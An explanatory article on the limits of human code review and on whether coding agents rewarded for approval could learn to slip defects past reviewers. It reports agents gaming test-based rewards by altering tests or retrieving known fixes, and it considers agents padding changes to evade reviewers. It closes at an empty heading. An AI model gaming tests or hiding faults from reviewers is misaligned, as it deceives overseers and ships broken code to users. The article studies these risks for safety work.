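# What human code review misses, and whether coding agents trained for approval exploit it

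## Code review and approval as a training signal

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. This is the norm at software companies and in large open-source projects. Reviewers look for mistakes, ask for clearer code, and approve or reject the change. A growing number of the changes they read come from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Developers can train these agents on signs that people accepted their earlier work, such as approved changes. But reviewers miss many defects in the code they approve, so an agent trained to win approval might learn to write better code, or it might learn to write code whose defects are harder for reviewers to notice.

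### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains of being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A programmer finds that the code checks whether the total is "more than" 50 instead of "at least" 50, corrects it, and adds an automated test with a 50-euro order. The programmer submits both edits in a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a title and description that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

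The reviewer mainly reads the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. Automated checks have already run the test suite and posted the results beside it. The reviewer comments on one line, asking for a named constant in place of the bare number 50. The author makes the edit and uploads a new version, the reviewer approves it, and the author merges it.

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe much the same sequence at Google, where reviewers mark an approved change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). They analysed the logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the whole process took a median of under four hours. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval itself. The record of a silent approval like this does not, alone, show whether the reviewer checked every line and found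 nothing to object to or only glanced at the diff.

Suppose the shop's invoicing program has its own copy of the comparison, in a file that the pull request doesn't touch, and still charges for delivery at exactly 50 euros. Every line in the diff is right, but the customer still gets a wrong invoice. This is a non-local defect, which a reader can recognise only by reasoning about code outside the lines under review. It is also a functional defect, because it makes the program behave wrongly. The reviewer missed it but caught the bare number 50, which was a maintainability issue, meaning a problem of naming, structure, style or documentation that leaves behaviour unchanged.

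### From inspection to modern review

Code review began as a much more laborious process. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure IBM had been using. A team of about four, including the designer, the coder and a tester, studied the material individually and then met under a moderator. One member, usually the coder, explained the logic to the group, covering every piece of it and every branch at least once. The team noted errors and left the repairs for later. For operating-system code, the pace was about 150 lines an hour, and one full inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours. Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

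Few organisations kept this up. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) attributes the low uptake to the time it took and the difficulty of scheduling meetings. It cites earlier work by Votta, who found that scheduling alone took up a fifth of inspection time, and that the meetings turned up few defects that readers had not already found while preparing alone.

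Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, call the practice that took over "modern code review". It is informal, supported by a software tool, and part of regular work. A reviewer usually reads alone, when there is time. In the six large open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues measured, including Linux and Apache, the median change ranged from 11 to 32 lines, and a review took hours or days, whereas an inspection took weeks. Rigby and colleagues regard this as an improvement because experts pick the changes they know about and small changes are easier to understand in full. But some of the rules require very little of a reviewer. Under the "lazy" policy on Apache and Subversion, a core developer posts a change with a deadline, and the project treats it as approved if nobody answers.

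Inspections aimed only to find errors, but modern review has several aims. When Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers at Microsoft for their main reason to review, 44% chose finding defects and 39% chose improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability and consistency. Another 9% chose keeping colleagues aware of changes, and 8% chose spreading knowledge through the team. At Google, one of the employees who introduced review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. So a reviewer who approves a change may mean that it is readable and follows the team's conventions, and may have no firm opinion on whether it works.

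### Why detection is hard to measure

Fagan also defined the basic measure, the detection rate, which he called "error detection efficiency". It is the number of errors an inspection finds divided by the number in the product before the inspection. The errors found are easy to count, but nobody knows the total for a real change, because undiscovered defects aren't recorded.

If a 200-line change contains 10 defects and the reviewer finds 4, the detection rate is 40% and the defect density (defects found per thousand lines reviewed) is 20. If another 200-line change contains only 5 defects and the reviewer again finds 4, the density is still 20, but the detection rate is 80%. A team that records only density cannot distinguish these two reviews, and cannot tell whether a low density reflects clean code or careless reading.

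Suppose the developer fixes the 4 defects that the reviewer found in the change with 10 defects, and the reviewer then approves it. The other 6 defects go into the product. This is a false approval, which happens whenever a reviewer judges code to be correct though it still has at least one defect. Some papers call this a false positive, but Rigby and colleagues use that term for the opposite mistake, a complaint about code that was fine.

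The total number of errors in real code is unknown, so any published detection rate relies on a substitute for it. Fagan reported a rate of 82% for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing then found another 8, and neither acceptance testing nor six months of use found any more. The 82% is 38 out of the 46 found. Any undiscovered errors would lower the rate, so it is best read as an upper limit. Fagan also used an assumed detection rate to estimate how many errors remained. If inspections find half of all errors, for example, one that finds 10 has missed about 10. This estimate depends on the assumed rate being accurate.

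Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting known defects in code, but the faults are then artificial. Records of modern review are less informative than those Fagan had. Rigby and colleagues could not compute even defect density for their open-source projects, because the projects kept no count of defects and a lack of comments could mean either that a change was clean or that reviewers had ignored it. They instead counted the "issues" that people discussed, which included questions and misunderstandings, and found a median of one or two per review.

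### Reward and reward hacking

Fagan insisted that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers. Training a coding agent on review outcomes applies roughly the same practice to a model.

The usual method for such training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, and a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely. The model isn't told what the reward measures. If attempts with heavily commented code happen to score higher, the model will write such code more often, whether or not it works any better.

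Developers want coding agents to write correct and useful code, but they can't compute correctness and usefulness directly. Instead they use a proxy reward, which is based on something they can measure, such as approval or a passed test. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every automatic check is only a proxy for what a person intended, and that training widens the gap between the proxy and the intention. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure, whether or not it intends to cheat.

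For example, when the team rewarded its own agents for passing tests, some of them looked up the original fix or altered the tests. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, agents "solved" 28.57% of tasks this way. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agents' actions, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

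*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes reward hacking from the ordinary case in which a wrong solution passes because the tests have a gap. Code review needs the same distinction, because reviewers can miss any author's mistakes. A missed mistake is reward hacking when training has made an agent more likely to produce the kind of change that reviewers miss.

### What can serve as reward for a coding agent

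The reward usually comes from tests. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The scoring program applies the agent's change to a fresh copy of the code, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that should start passing does so and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise. No person has to judge the result, but the tests catch a fault only if somebody thought of it when writing them, and in the shop nobody wrote a test for the invoice. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that such a reward also doesn't distinguish between two changes that both pass, even if one is needlessly complex or weakens input validation. Human reviewers can catch such problems, which is a reason to include their verdicts in the reward as well.

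| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Does a person have to notice a fault for the signal to register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | All required tests pass | No, but a test must cover the fault |
| Acceptance | A user keeps the edit, or a reviewer approves it | Yes, while reading |
| Merge | The change enters the shared code | Yes, unless an automated check blocks it |
| Reviewer comments | Few objections or requests for changes | Yes |
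| Later edits | The agent's lines stay in place | Yes, and people also rewrite sound code |
| Reverts | Nobody undoes the change | Usually, though often only after something has failed |

Signals from people are scarce as well as indirect. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 152,000 stretches of real work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. They could attach a merge outcome to only 6% of them. For 4% they could compute "code survival", the share of the agent's added or modified lines still present in the final merged diff. Neither measure would detect the shop's faulty invoice, because the pull request merged and every line of the final version survived. The merge label is also coarse. Several conversations may contribute to one pull request, and a user may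 repair the agent's work by hand before merging it, so that the agent gets credit for the repair. User ratings have a similar flaw, since a user may rate the work before discovering the bug.

Later events, such as reverts, are no more reliable as a signal. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not treat reverts as a main outcome, because developers also undo changes when they reorganise or redesign code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which manually inspected 717 pull requests by agents, concludes that a pull request's outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the same score means different things depending on whether it comes from a test suite, another model or a developer's review.

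Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests and winning human acceptance are different achievements. They trained critics, models that predict from the record of an agent's work whether it succeeded. Critics that had learned only from test results did no better than chance (0.5) at predicting which real changes would merge or survive, scoring 0.48 and 0.45. Some of this failure may instead come from differences between the benchmark tasks and real conversations.

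Even so, training agents on code that people keep can help. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent to imitate 3,673 stretches of work whose code had survived intact, it solved 50.4% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 46.6%. Training on the same amount of randomly chosen work brought no gain. Tests scored the results, so the improvement reflects more than a better ability to please people. But the training was a single round of imitation, which leaves much less room for reward hacking than reinforcement learning does. The company Cursor already uses reinforcement learning commercially, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how it turns users' responses into reward.

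### The question in three parts

*The Verification Horizon* rates human expert review as faithful to what people want and robust against gaming, with cost as its only drawback. The robustness is doubtful, because agents may be able to exploit some weaknesses of review but not others. For example, reviewers may find a smaller share of the defects in long changes, but three questions must be settled before anyone can say that an agent rewarded for approval would exploit this.

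1. Is the weakness present in people? The detection rate has to fall as changes get longer, in a setting where the number of defects is known or at least well estimated.
2. Would training reward its use? The agent must be able to make its changes longer, and faulty changes must earn more reward long than short. The worry is that approval rewards an undetected fault as if it were correct code, but a test or a later revert that feeds into the same reward could cancel the gain.
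3. Has anyone seen a trained model use it? That would take a comparison of the same model before and after training, with changes growing longer and approvals rising while correctness does not.

An agent can find a weakness in its reward without training reinforcing the behavior of exploiting it. In the Qwen Team's experiments, agents tampered with the tests in 3.69% of attempts, and those attempts earned the reward 47.29% of the time, compared with 59.99% for the average attempt. Agents retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.32% of attempts, and those earned the reward 72.34% of the time. On these figures, training would reinforce retrieval but not tampering. These are only correlations, though, and agents may tamper mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway. The equivalent test for approval would compare how often reviewers pass long faulty changes with how often they pass short ones.

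## What records of past reviews show about size and speed

Common advice to code reviewers is to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, and no faster than about 500 lines an hour. If the advice is right, an agent could get more defects past reviewers by making its changes longer or easier to skim. These limits come from a study of reviews at the technology company Cisco and are based on defect density, not detection rates.

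### The Cisco study

Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, before adding it to the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each. The median change at Google was 24 lines, although a few very large changes could account for much of the Cisco average. Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was production code, not an academic exercise.

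Smart Bear ran and published the study, and the developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool that Smart Bear sells. The tool recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects that reviewers logged. The analysts did not fully trust the defect log. According to Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which quotes the study at length, they picked about 300 reviews at random, read the discussions and counted the defects themselves. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so the named constant that the shop's reviewer asked for would count the same as a wrong delivery charge. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. The analysts found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines in the rest.

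*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary on AgileConnection, also mentions 300 randomly chosen reviews, but only ones in which the author had annotated the code. The two accounts may therefore describe different samples.

According to the summary, defect density "decreased dramatically" above 200 lines, which makes 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Conley quotes the finding that reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour were above average at uncovering defects, while defect density was below average in 87% of cases where they went faster than 450. Smart Bear therefore advised reviewers to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suspected that anyone above 1,000 wasn't looking at the code at all. It also advised them to stop after about an hour, partly because 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes that long, whereas Fagan had allowed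 two hours.

Smart Bear sold the review tool, so it had an interest in showing that review with the tool works well. It claimed that reviewers using the tool found defects seven times as fast as in four earlier studies of traditional inspection, but nobody at Cisco did traditional inspections for comparison. Smart Bear had a less obvious commercial interest in the limits on size and speed.

Later versions of the advice claim more than the data support. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a listing for a white paper, says that reviewers who stay within the limits achieve a "yield" of 70–90%. If yield means the detection rate, as it usually does, density figures can't support that claim. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats an older, stricter limit of 200 lines an hour and treats it as established that large diffs make reviewers worse at finding defects.

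### The arithmetic of density

Defect density depends on reading speed by definition:

defects per line = defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

Suppose a reviewer finds 12 defects an hour at any reading speed. At 200 lines an hour, the density of defects found is 12 ÷ 200, or 60 per thousand lines. At 800 lines an hour, it is 12 ÷ 800, or 15 per thousand. The density falls by three quarters even though the reviewer still finds defects at the same hourly rate.

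Smart Bear's figures come close to this case. In passages that Conley quotes, the company reported that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever their size, and called the hourly rate "constant across all the reviews regardless of external factors". If that rate is constant, defect density must fall as review speed rises.

Fast reading may still be harmful. If all the code contained 80 defects per thousand lines, the slow reading caught 75% of them and the fast reading only 19%. But if the reviewer sped up on simple code that contained 20 defects per thousand lines, the fast reading also caught 75%. The Cisco data are consistent with both possibilities.

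Code that is hard to follow probably takes longer to read and contains more defects, so reviewers would find more defects per line in slow reviews even if speed didn't affect what they noticed. Finding defects also slows a review, because the reviewer stops to investigate each problem and write a comment.

The results on size have a similar weakness, because the number of lines is again part of both quantities. One correction gives a density of 100 per thousand lines in a ten-line change, but only 1 in a 1,000-line change. Short reviews can therefore reach very high densities by chance, and Smart Bear did find that reviews under 200 lines often had several times the average density. Still, the density would stay level if long changes had just as many defects per line and reviewers found the same share of them. The drop in density means that reviewers found a smaller share in long changes,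 or that long changes had fewer defects per line, which could happen if they contained a lot of repetitive edits.

Smart Bear attributed the drop in defect density to reviewers taking less care over each file because they don't want to spend weeks on a large change. But the company also found no clear relation between the amount of code and how fast people read it. If neither reading speed nor the number of defects found per hour changed with size, defect density shouldn't have changed much either. The study mentions a few short reviews with exceptionally high hourly rates, and these may account for much of the drop.

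### Programmers who reviewed their own code

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, avoided the problem with density by measuring the detection rate, which they call "defect removal effectiveness". Their data came from the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write a series of programs and keep detailed records of their own work. The two data sets had 371 and 246 programs. Besides ordinary regression, they used mixed models, which allow for stable differences between individuals. Without that allowance, good programmers who also read slowly could make slow review look more effective than it is.

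Kemerer and Paulk found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after accounting for the programmer's ability and other parts of the process. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

Paulk's (2005) dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, analyses records from the same course and gives a better idea of how large the effect was. The programmers logged the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect, so Paulk could work out how many were present at the time of the review. Like Fagan's 82%, the resulting rates are upper limits.

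| Code under review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Course programs in C, read by their author | 42% of defects removed | 52% |
| Course programs in C++, read by their author | 44% | 53% |

The gap of about ten percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Whether a programmer kept to the limit explained only 2 to 3% of the variation between reviews, and many reviews caught either all of the defects or none. Paulk found no particular speed at which performance dropped. Program length had no significant effect on the share of defects removed.

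All of these programmers reviewed their own code. An author knows what the code is supposed to do but can easily repeat a wrong assumption when reviewing it, whereas a colleague has to work out the intention from the diff. The programmers also reviewed the code before compiling it, so the compiler would have reported some of the defects they caught. The benefit of reading slowly could be larger or smaller for someone reviewing a colleague's pull request.

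Paulk's limited data on people inspecting each other's code gives the advice less support. In a pilot project with five programmers and 15 modules, slower reviews of one's own code again caught a larger share of the defects, but the relation was not statistically significant for team inspections. Paulk also analysed 162 formal code inspections from a long-running project that maintained a high-reliability system. Teams that went faster than 250 lines an hour found about 72% of the defects, and teams that kept to that limit found about 61%. Neither that difference nor the effect of program size was statistically significant.

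Paulk suggests that the project had so many quality controls that a lapse in one of them hardly mattered. This could explain why almost no problems appeared after release, but not why the fast inspections found at least as many of the defects as slower ones did.

### Tracing bugs back to reviewed changes

Most teams don't log defects as carefully as the programmers on that course, so researchers who study ordinary code review often look for bugs found after the review. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this with 28,127 reviews from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The reviews covered changes that developers had added to the shared code in 2013.

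They used a standard method called the SZZ algorithm to find which changes had introduced bugs. It starts from a change that fixed a bug, lists the lines that the fix removed or replaced, and finds the earlier change that last touched each of those lines. If that earlier change predates the bug report, the algorithm marks it as having introduced the bug.

By this method, 54% of the reviews had approved a change that introduced a bug. The true figure is probably lower, because Kononenko and colleagues had to treat every linked change as a bug fix, and Mozilla's bug tracker also holds requests for new features and documentation. Replacing sound code to add a feature could therefore make the original change look faulty. When they checked the algorithm's output for 100 changes by hand, they found that 9% of the earlier changes it identified were wrong, because the fix had altered only formatting,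 comments or blank lines from those changes. Earlier researchers had estimated 30% and 42% for Mozilla, using older data.

The algorithm also misses bugs whose fixes only add lines, because such a fix leaves no earlier lines to trace. It handles non-local defects badly too. When someone corrects the shop's invoicing program, the algorithm will trace the bug to whoever last edited the comparison in that file, so the pull request whose reviewer overlooked the second copy will count as clean.

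The Mozilla data include only the final versions of changes that reviewers approved, so even an accurate figure of 54% would not be the share of faulty changes that reviewers miss. Suppose 54 out of 100 approved changes contain a bug. The records don't show whether reviewers caught and corrected bugs in another 54 changes, which would be half of all the faulty ones, or in only 6, which would be one in ten.

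Kononenko and colleagues also found that changes were more likely to have introduced a bug if they had more lines, touched more files, or had a reviewer with less experience or a longer queue of waiting reviews. This held in all four of their data sets (Mozilla as a whole and its three largest modules). All the factors they measured, including these, explained 12 to 17% of the variation. The study excluded changes over 650 lines, and the median change was 34 lines long, so at least half of the changes were far below Smart Bear's 200-line limit.

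They took the result on size to mean that reviewers miss bugs more easily in larger changes. But a larger change also gives its author more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every line has a 1% chance of containing a bug, and reviewers catch half of all bugs however long the change is. After review, about 5% of ten-line changes and 39% of 100-line changes will still contain at least one bug.

A long change is riskier for a team that relies on the code, whichever explanation is right. But the explanation matters a lot for what an agent could learn, because padding a faulty change with extra lines helps the agent only if it makes reviewers less likely to notice the original fault.

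### Hasty reviews and silent approvals

Speed is harder than size to recover from such records. Review tools store when a change arrived and when someone approved it, but usually not how long anyone spent reading it. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, therefore called a review hasty if the time from upload to approval was too short to read the change at 200 lines an hour. For a 24-line change, that means approval within about seven minutes. Under this definition, a review isn't hasty if the reviewer leaves the change for two days and then glances at it for ten seconds.

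The study covered two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which are toolkits for 3D graphics and image analysis. For each component, it compared the review history with the number of defects developers fixed in the six months after the release. Its models accounted for other factors that predict defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

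Components had fewer defects afterwards when people had reviewed a larger share of the changes to them, but the effect was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, reviewers had approved every change to 222 of the 254 components that turned out to have defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at fully reviewed components, which left enough data for three releases. A high share of silent approvals predicted more defects in all three, while a high share of hasty reviews did so only in Qt 5.1. For a typical Qt 5.0 component with over 90% silent approvals, the model predicted at least three defects after release.

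These results did not hold up well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on McIntosh's Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. Many of the measures overlap, so an analyst has to choose which to keep. The apparent effect of review changed with that choice and from one release to another. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones. The best predictors were still earlier defects, the size of the module and who had written it.

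They also fitted a Bayesian network, a model of which measures depend directly on which others, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Silent approvals were more common in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. A silent approval may therefore be a sign that a file is troublesome rather than the reason its defects got through.

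More data of this kind wouldn't settle the question, because nobody assigned the changes to reviewers at random. A team may send its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers, which makes careful review look ineffective. Hasty review may look harmless because the team quickly approves work from a trusted colleague who rarely makes mistakes. Statistical controls can correct for these habits only if someone has measured the risk the team perceived. To find out whether length or haste causes reviewers to miss defects, researchers would have to plant the same defect in a long change and a short one, or vary how long reviewers have to find it.

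### Comments on larger changes

Review comments also give some idea of how people cope with large changes. Bosu and colleagues studied comments at Microsoft and found that the more files a change touched, the smaller the share of comments that were useful. The decline became noticeable only at about 20 files, so it has little bearing on the typical small pull request. A comment can also be useful without being about a defect.

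Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten additional files reduce the odds by about 60%. They interpret this as reviewers spreading their attention more thinly, but part of the effect could again be arithmetic. If a reviewer writes three comments on every pull request, a file in a larger pull request is less likely to receive one, however carefully the reviewer read it.

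Rahman and colleagues also checked whether developers later had to fix bugs in the same files. The risk was lowest for pull requests with around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. If the only problem were that large changes overwhelm reviewers, the smallest pull requests would have had the lowest risk. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context to judge it. Small pull requests may also contain a larger share of urgent repairs to code that was already fragile.

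Their measure of later bugs is crude. It linked 56.7% of the files that reviewers saw first in a pull request to later bugs, and 61.5% of those they saw thirtieth. Since more than half of all files end up in a bug fix, the measure probably depends a good deal on how often people work on a file, regardless of what happened in the review.

Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Kononenko and colleagues had found that in two of four data sets from Mozilla, changes with more reviewer comments were slightly more likely to have introduced a bug. They suspected that reviewers write more when a change worries them. If so, the comments may well have prevented some bugs in code that was more likely than most to contain them.

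## What reviewers comment on: maintainability more than faults

Several researchers have sorted what reviewers find by type, because a simple count of comments treats a request for a clearer name the same as a report of a wrong result. Most of the findings concern maintainability, and the usual summary is three maintainability issues for every functional defect. If an agent loses reward with each objection, this ratio determines which kind of objection it gains most by avoiding. The ratio doesn't measure how many functional defects reviewers overlook.

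### Where the three-to-one figure comes from

The ratio goes back at least to *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (Siy and Votta, 2001), which found that 60% of the issues from a set of code inspections had little or nothing to do with how the program visibly behaved. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) reports that another 18% were functional defects and 22% were false alarms. Excluding the false alarms, 77% of the issues concerned maintainability.

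Mäntylä and Lassenius wanted to know whether this held elsewhere. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software, recorded them, and labelled the 388 findings. They also analysed 371 findings from 23 reviews of short Java classes by students on a university course. They counted anything the review team agreed was a shortcoming, a definition about as broad as the Cisco study's. They classed a finding as functional if it could affect the running program or if they couldn't tell. The rest were "evolvability defects", their term for maintainability issues.

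Excluding false alarms, maintainability issues made up 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students'. The paper gives the ratio of maintainability issues to other findings as 3:1 to 5:1, though the students' ratio of 85 to 15 is closer to 6:1. The students' grades depended partly on how many defects they logged, which may have encouraged them to list small points.

Formatting, such as indentation and blank lines, accounted for only about a tenth of the maintainability issues in each group. At the company, about a third concerned documentation, which included names as well as comments. Another 55% concerned structure, such as a function in the wrong place or a needlessly complicated solution.

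Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, looked at what developers changed during review instead of what reviewers said. They considered over 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, and found only two that consistently did so: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They classified 1,469 changes that developers made between submitting code and getting it accepted, again counting doubtful cases as functional. Maintainability changes made up 69% of the changes in GROMACS, and 75% and 81% in two samples from ConQAT.

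These shares rest on relatively few reviews, because a single task can supply many changes. One task supplied 93 of the 216 changes in GROMACS, and another supplied 208 of the 892 in the larger ConQAT sample. The ratio also depends on what counts as one change. Beller and colleagues generally split edits as finely as they could, but preferred to count a large functional modification as one.

Beller's figure is a share of changes, not comments. Between 10 and 22% of the changes were not prompted by a review comment, and GROMACS developers made no change in response to 35% of reviewers' suggestions. Later papers have treated the figure as if it described comments. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites Beller's result under the heading of comment types, and *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) says that maintainability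 accounts for "roughly 75% of comments".

### What Microsoft's reviewers wrote

Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments, from 200 discussion threads in Microsoft's review tool, into nine categories. The largest category, with 165 comments, was code improvement, split almost evenly between better coding practices, unused code and readability. The second largest was about understanding the change. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments, about half as many as code improvement. More than half of all the comments belonged to neither category.

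The true ratio of maintainability comments to fault comments at Microsoft may have been higher. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments, so they left out any remark that the code's author acted on without replying. A request to rename a variable probably needs less discussion than a possible bug, so the sample probably left out more maintainability comments than fault comments.

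Finding defects was programmers' most common main reason for reviewing code, and they had expected more comments about them. Some managers hoped that reviewers would catch design errors, but 65 of the 78 defect comments were about logical slips, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and only six were about high-level problems.

A 2015 paper from the same company, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, was more pessimistic. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, while at least 50% concern maintainability. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and doesn't give the number of comments or the method of sorting them. Its title is also stronger than its text, where the claim is that reviews "often" fail to find defects serious enough to block a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* still cites the 15% figure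 as evidence that feedback about defects is scarce.

| Source | What was counted | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Findings in review meetings | 77% | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Findings in group logs | 85% | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes made during review | 69–81% | 19–31% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments | 29% | 14% |
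| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments | At least 50% | About 15% |

Suppose an agent lost the same amount of reward for each finding that the company's reviewers raised. It could avoid about three quarters of the penalty by writing clearer code, even if the code worked no more often than before. Clearer code is worth having, so this would not be reward hacking. But the higher reward would not be evidence of fewer bugs.

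### Comment shares and detection rates

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post replying to Czerwonka and colleagues, objects that their 15% figure doesn't measure the detection rate, which is the share of the defects in the code that reviewers find. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them each point to a different functional defect. The reviewers found every such defect if the code contained 15, but only a tenth of them if it contained 150. The share of comments is 15% in both cases, and it would rise to 100% if the reviewers stopped commenting on anything else, even though they would find no more defects.

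The record of the online shop's review contains a single comment, about the bare number 50, and would have looked the same if the invoicing program had been correct.

According to the blog post, if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would have included a comment about a defect. That is a little optimistic. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of being about a defect, the share of four-comment reviews with at least one such comment is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. The share could reach 60% if no review had more than one, and would be much lower if most of the defect comments were on a few bad changes. The post also argues that review is effective because reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes, but that rate doesn't measure what share of the defects they find either.

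The ratio of findings depends on two other ratios:

maintainability issues found ÷ functional defects found = (maintainability issues present ÷ functional defects present) × (detection rate for maintainability issues ÷ detection rate for functional defects)

Three very different situations can therefore produce 75 findings about maintainability and 25 about functional defects:

| Situation | Maintainability issues found | Functional defects found |
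|---|---|---|
| There is more style to comment on | 75 of 150 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Attention goes to style | 75 of 100 (75%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Attention goes to faults | 75 of 300 (25%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

"Style" here means maintainability in general. The studies that classified findings give the two numerators but not the totals, so they can't show which row is closest to real reviews.

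### Why maintainability issues might dominate

Reviewed code may contain more maintainability issues than functional defects. Developers usually run their code before submitting it, which can expose a wrong result but not a bad name. At the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, developers had tried out their features before the review. The students had already run automated tests, and each group reviewed whichever member's program had the highest grade for correctness. Their optional checklist had 22 items on functional defects and 12 on maintainability, and 60% of the students said they used it. They still reported mostly maintainability issues, which suggests that few functional defects were left to find.

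Mäntylä and Lassenius also compared eight data sets, including their own two. Maintainability issues were the majority in seven, but the proportions varied a lot. In one case, they thought reviewers had found more functional defects because the code had gone through only minimal tests beforehand.

Another possibility is that maintainability issues are easier to see. A reviewer can often judge a name or a code comment from the diff alone, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* points out, but has to work out how a change behaves to find a functional defect. Bacchelli and Bird favour this explanation. The programmers they surveyed said finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and much more than improving the code did. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems. 82% of the programmers said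 people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they generally described as deeper.

These are opinions, though, and Bacchelli and Bird did not measure how many defects the less knowledgeable reviewers missed. Some maintainability issues are also hard to spot, because noticing that a different solution would be better takes skill and a good knowledge of the development environment, according to Mäntylä and Lassenius. The company's reviewers also found a few functional defects outside the change they were reviewing. The shop's reviewer would have had to do the same to catch the problem with the invoice.

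Reviewers may also concentrate on maintainability because their team wants them to, as at Google. But this can't be the whole explanation, because developers also value comments about faults. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* cites a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners ranked comments on functional defects among the five most useful types, above those on documentation and code organisation. What reviewers look for seems to affect which kinds of comments they make. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI review tools raise maintainability and documentation much less often than people do, and in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of comments by one tool, CodeRabbit, were functional.

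### Comparing detection rates for both kinds

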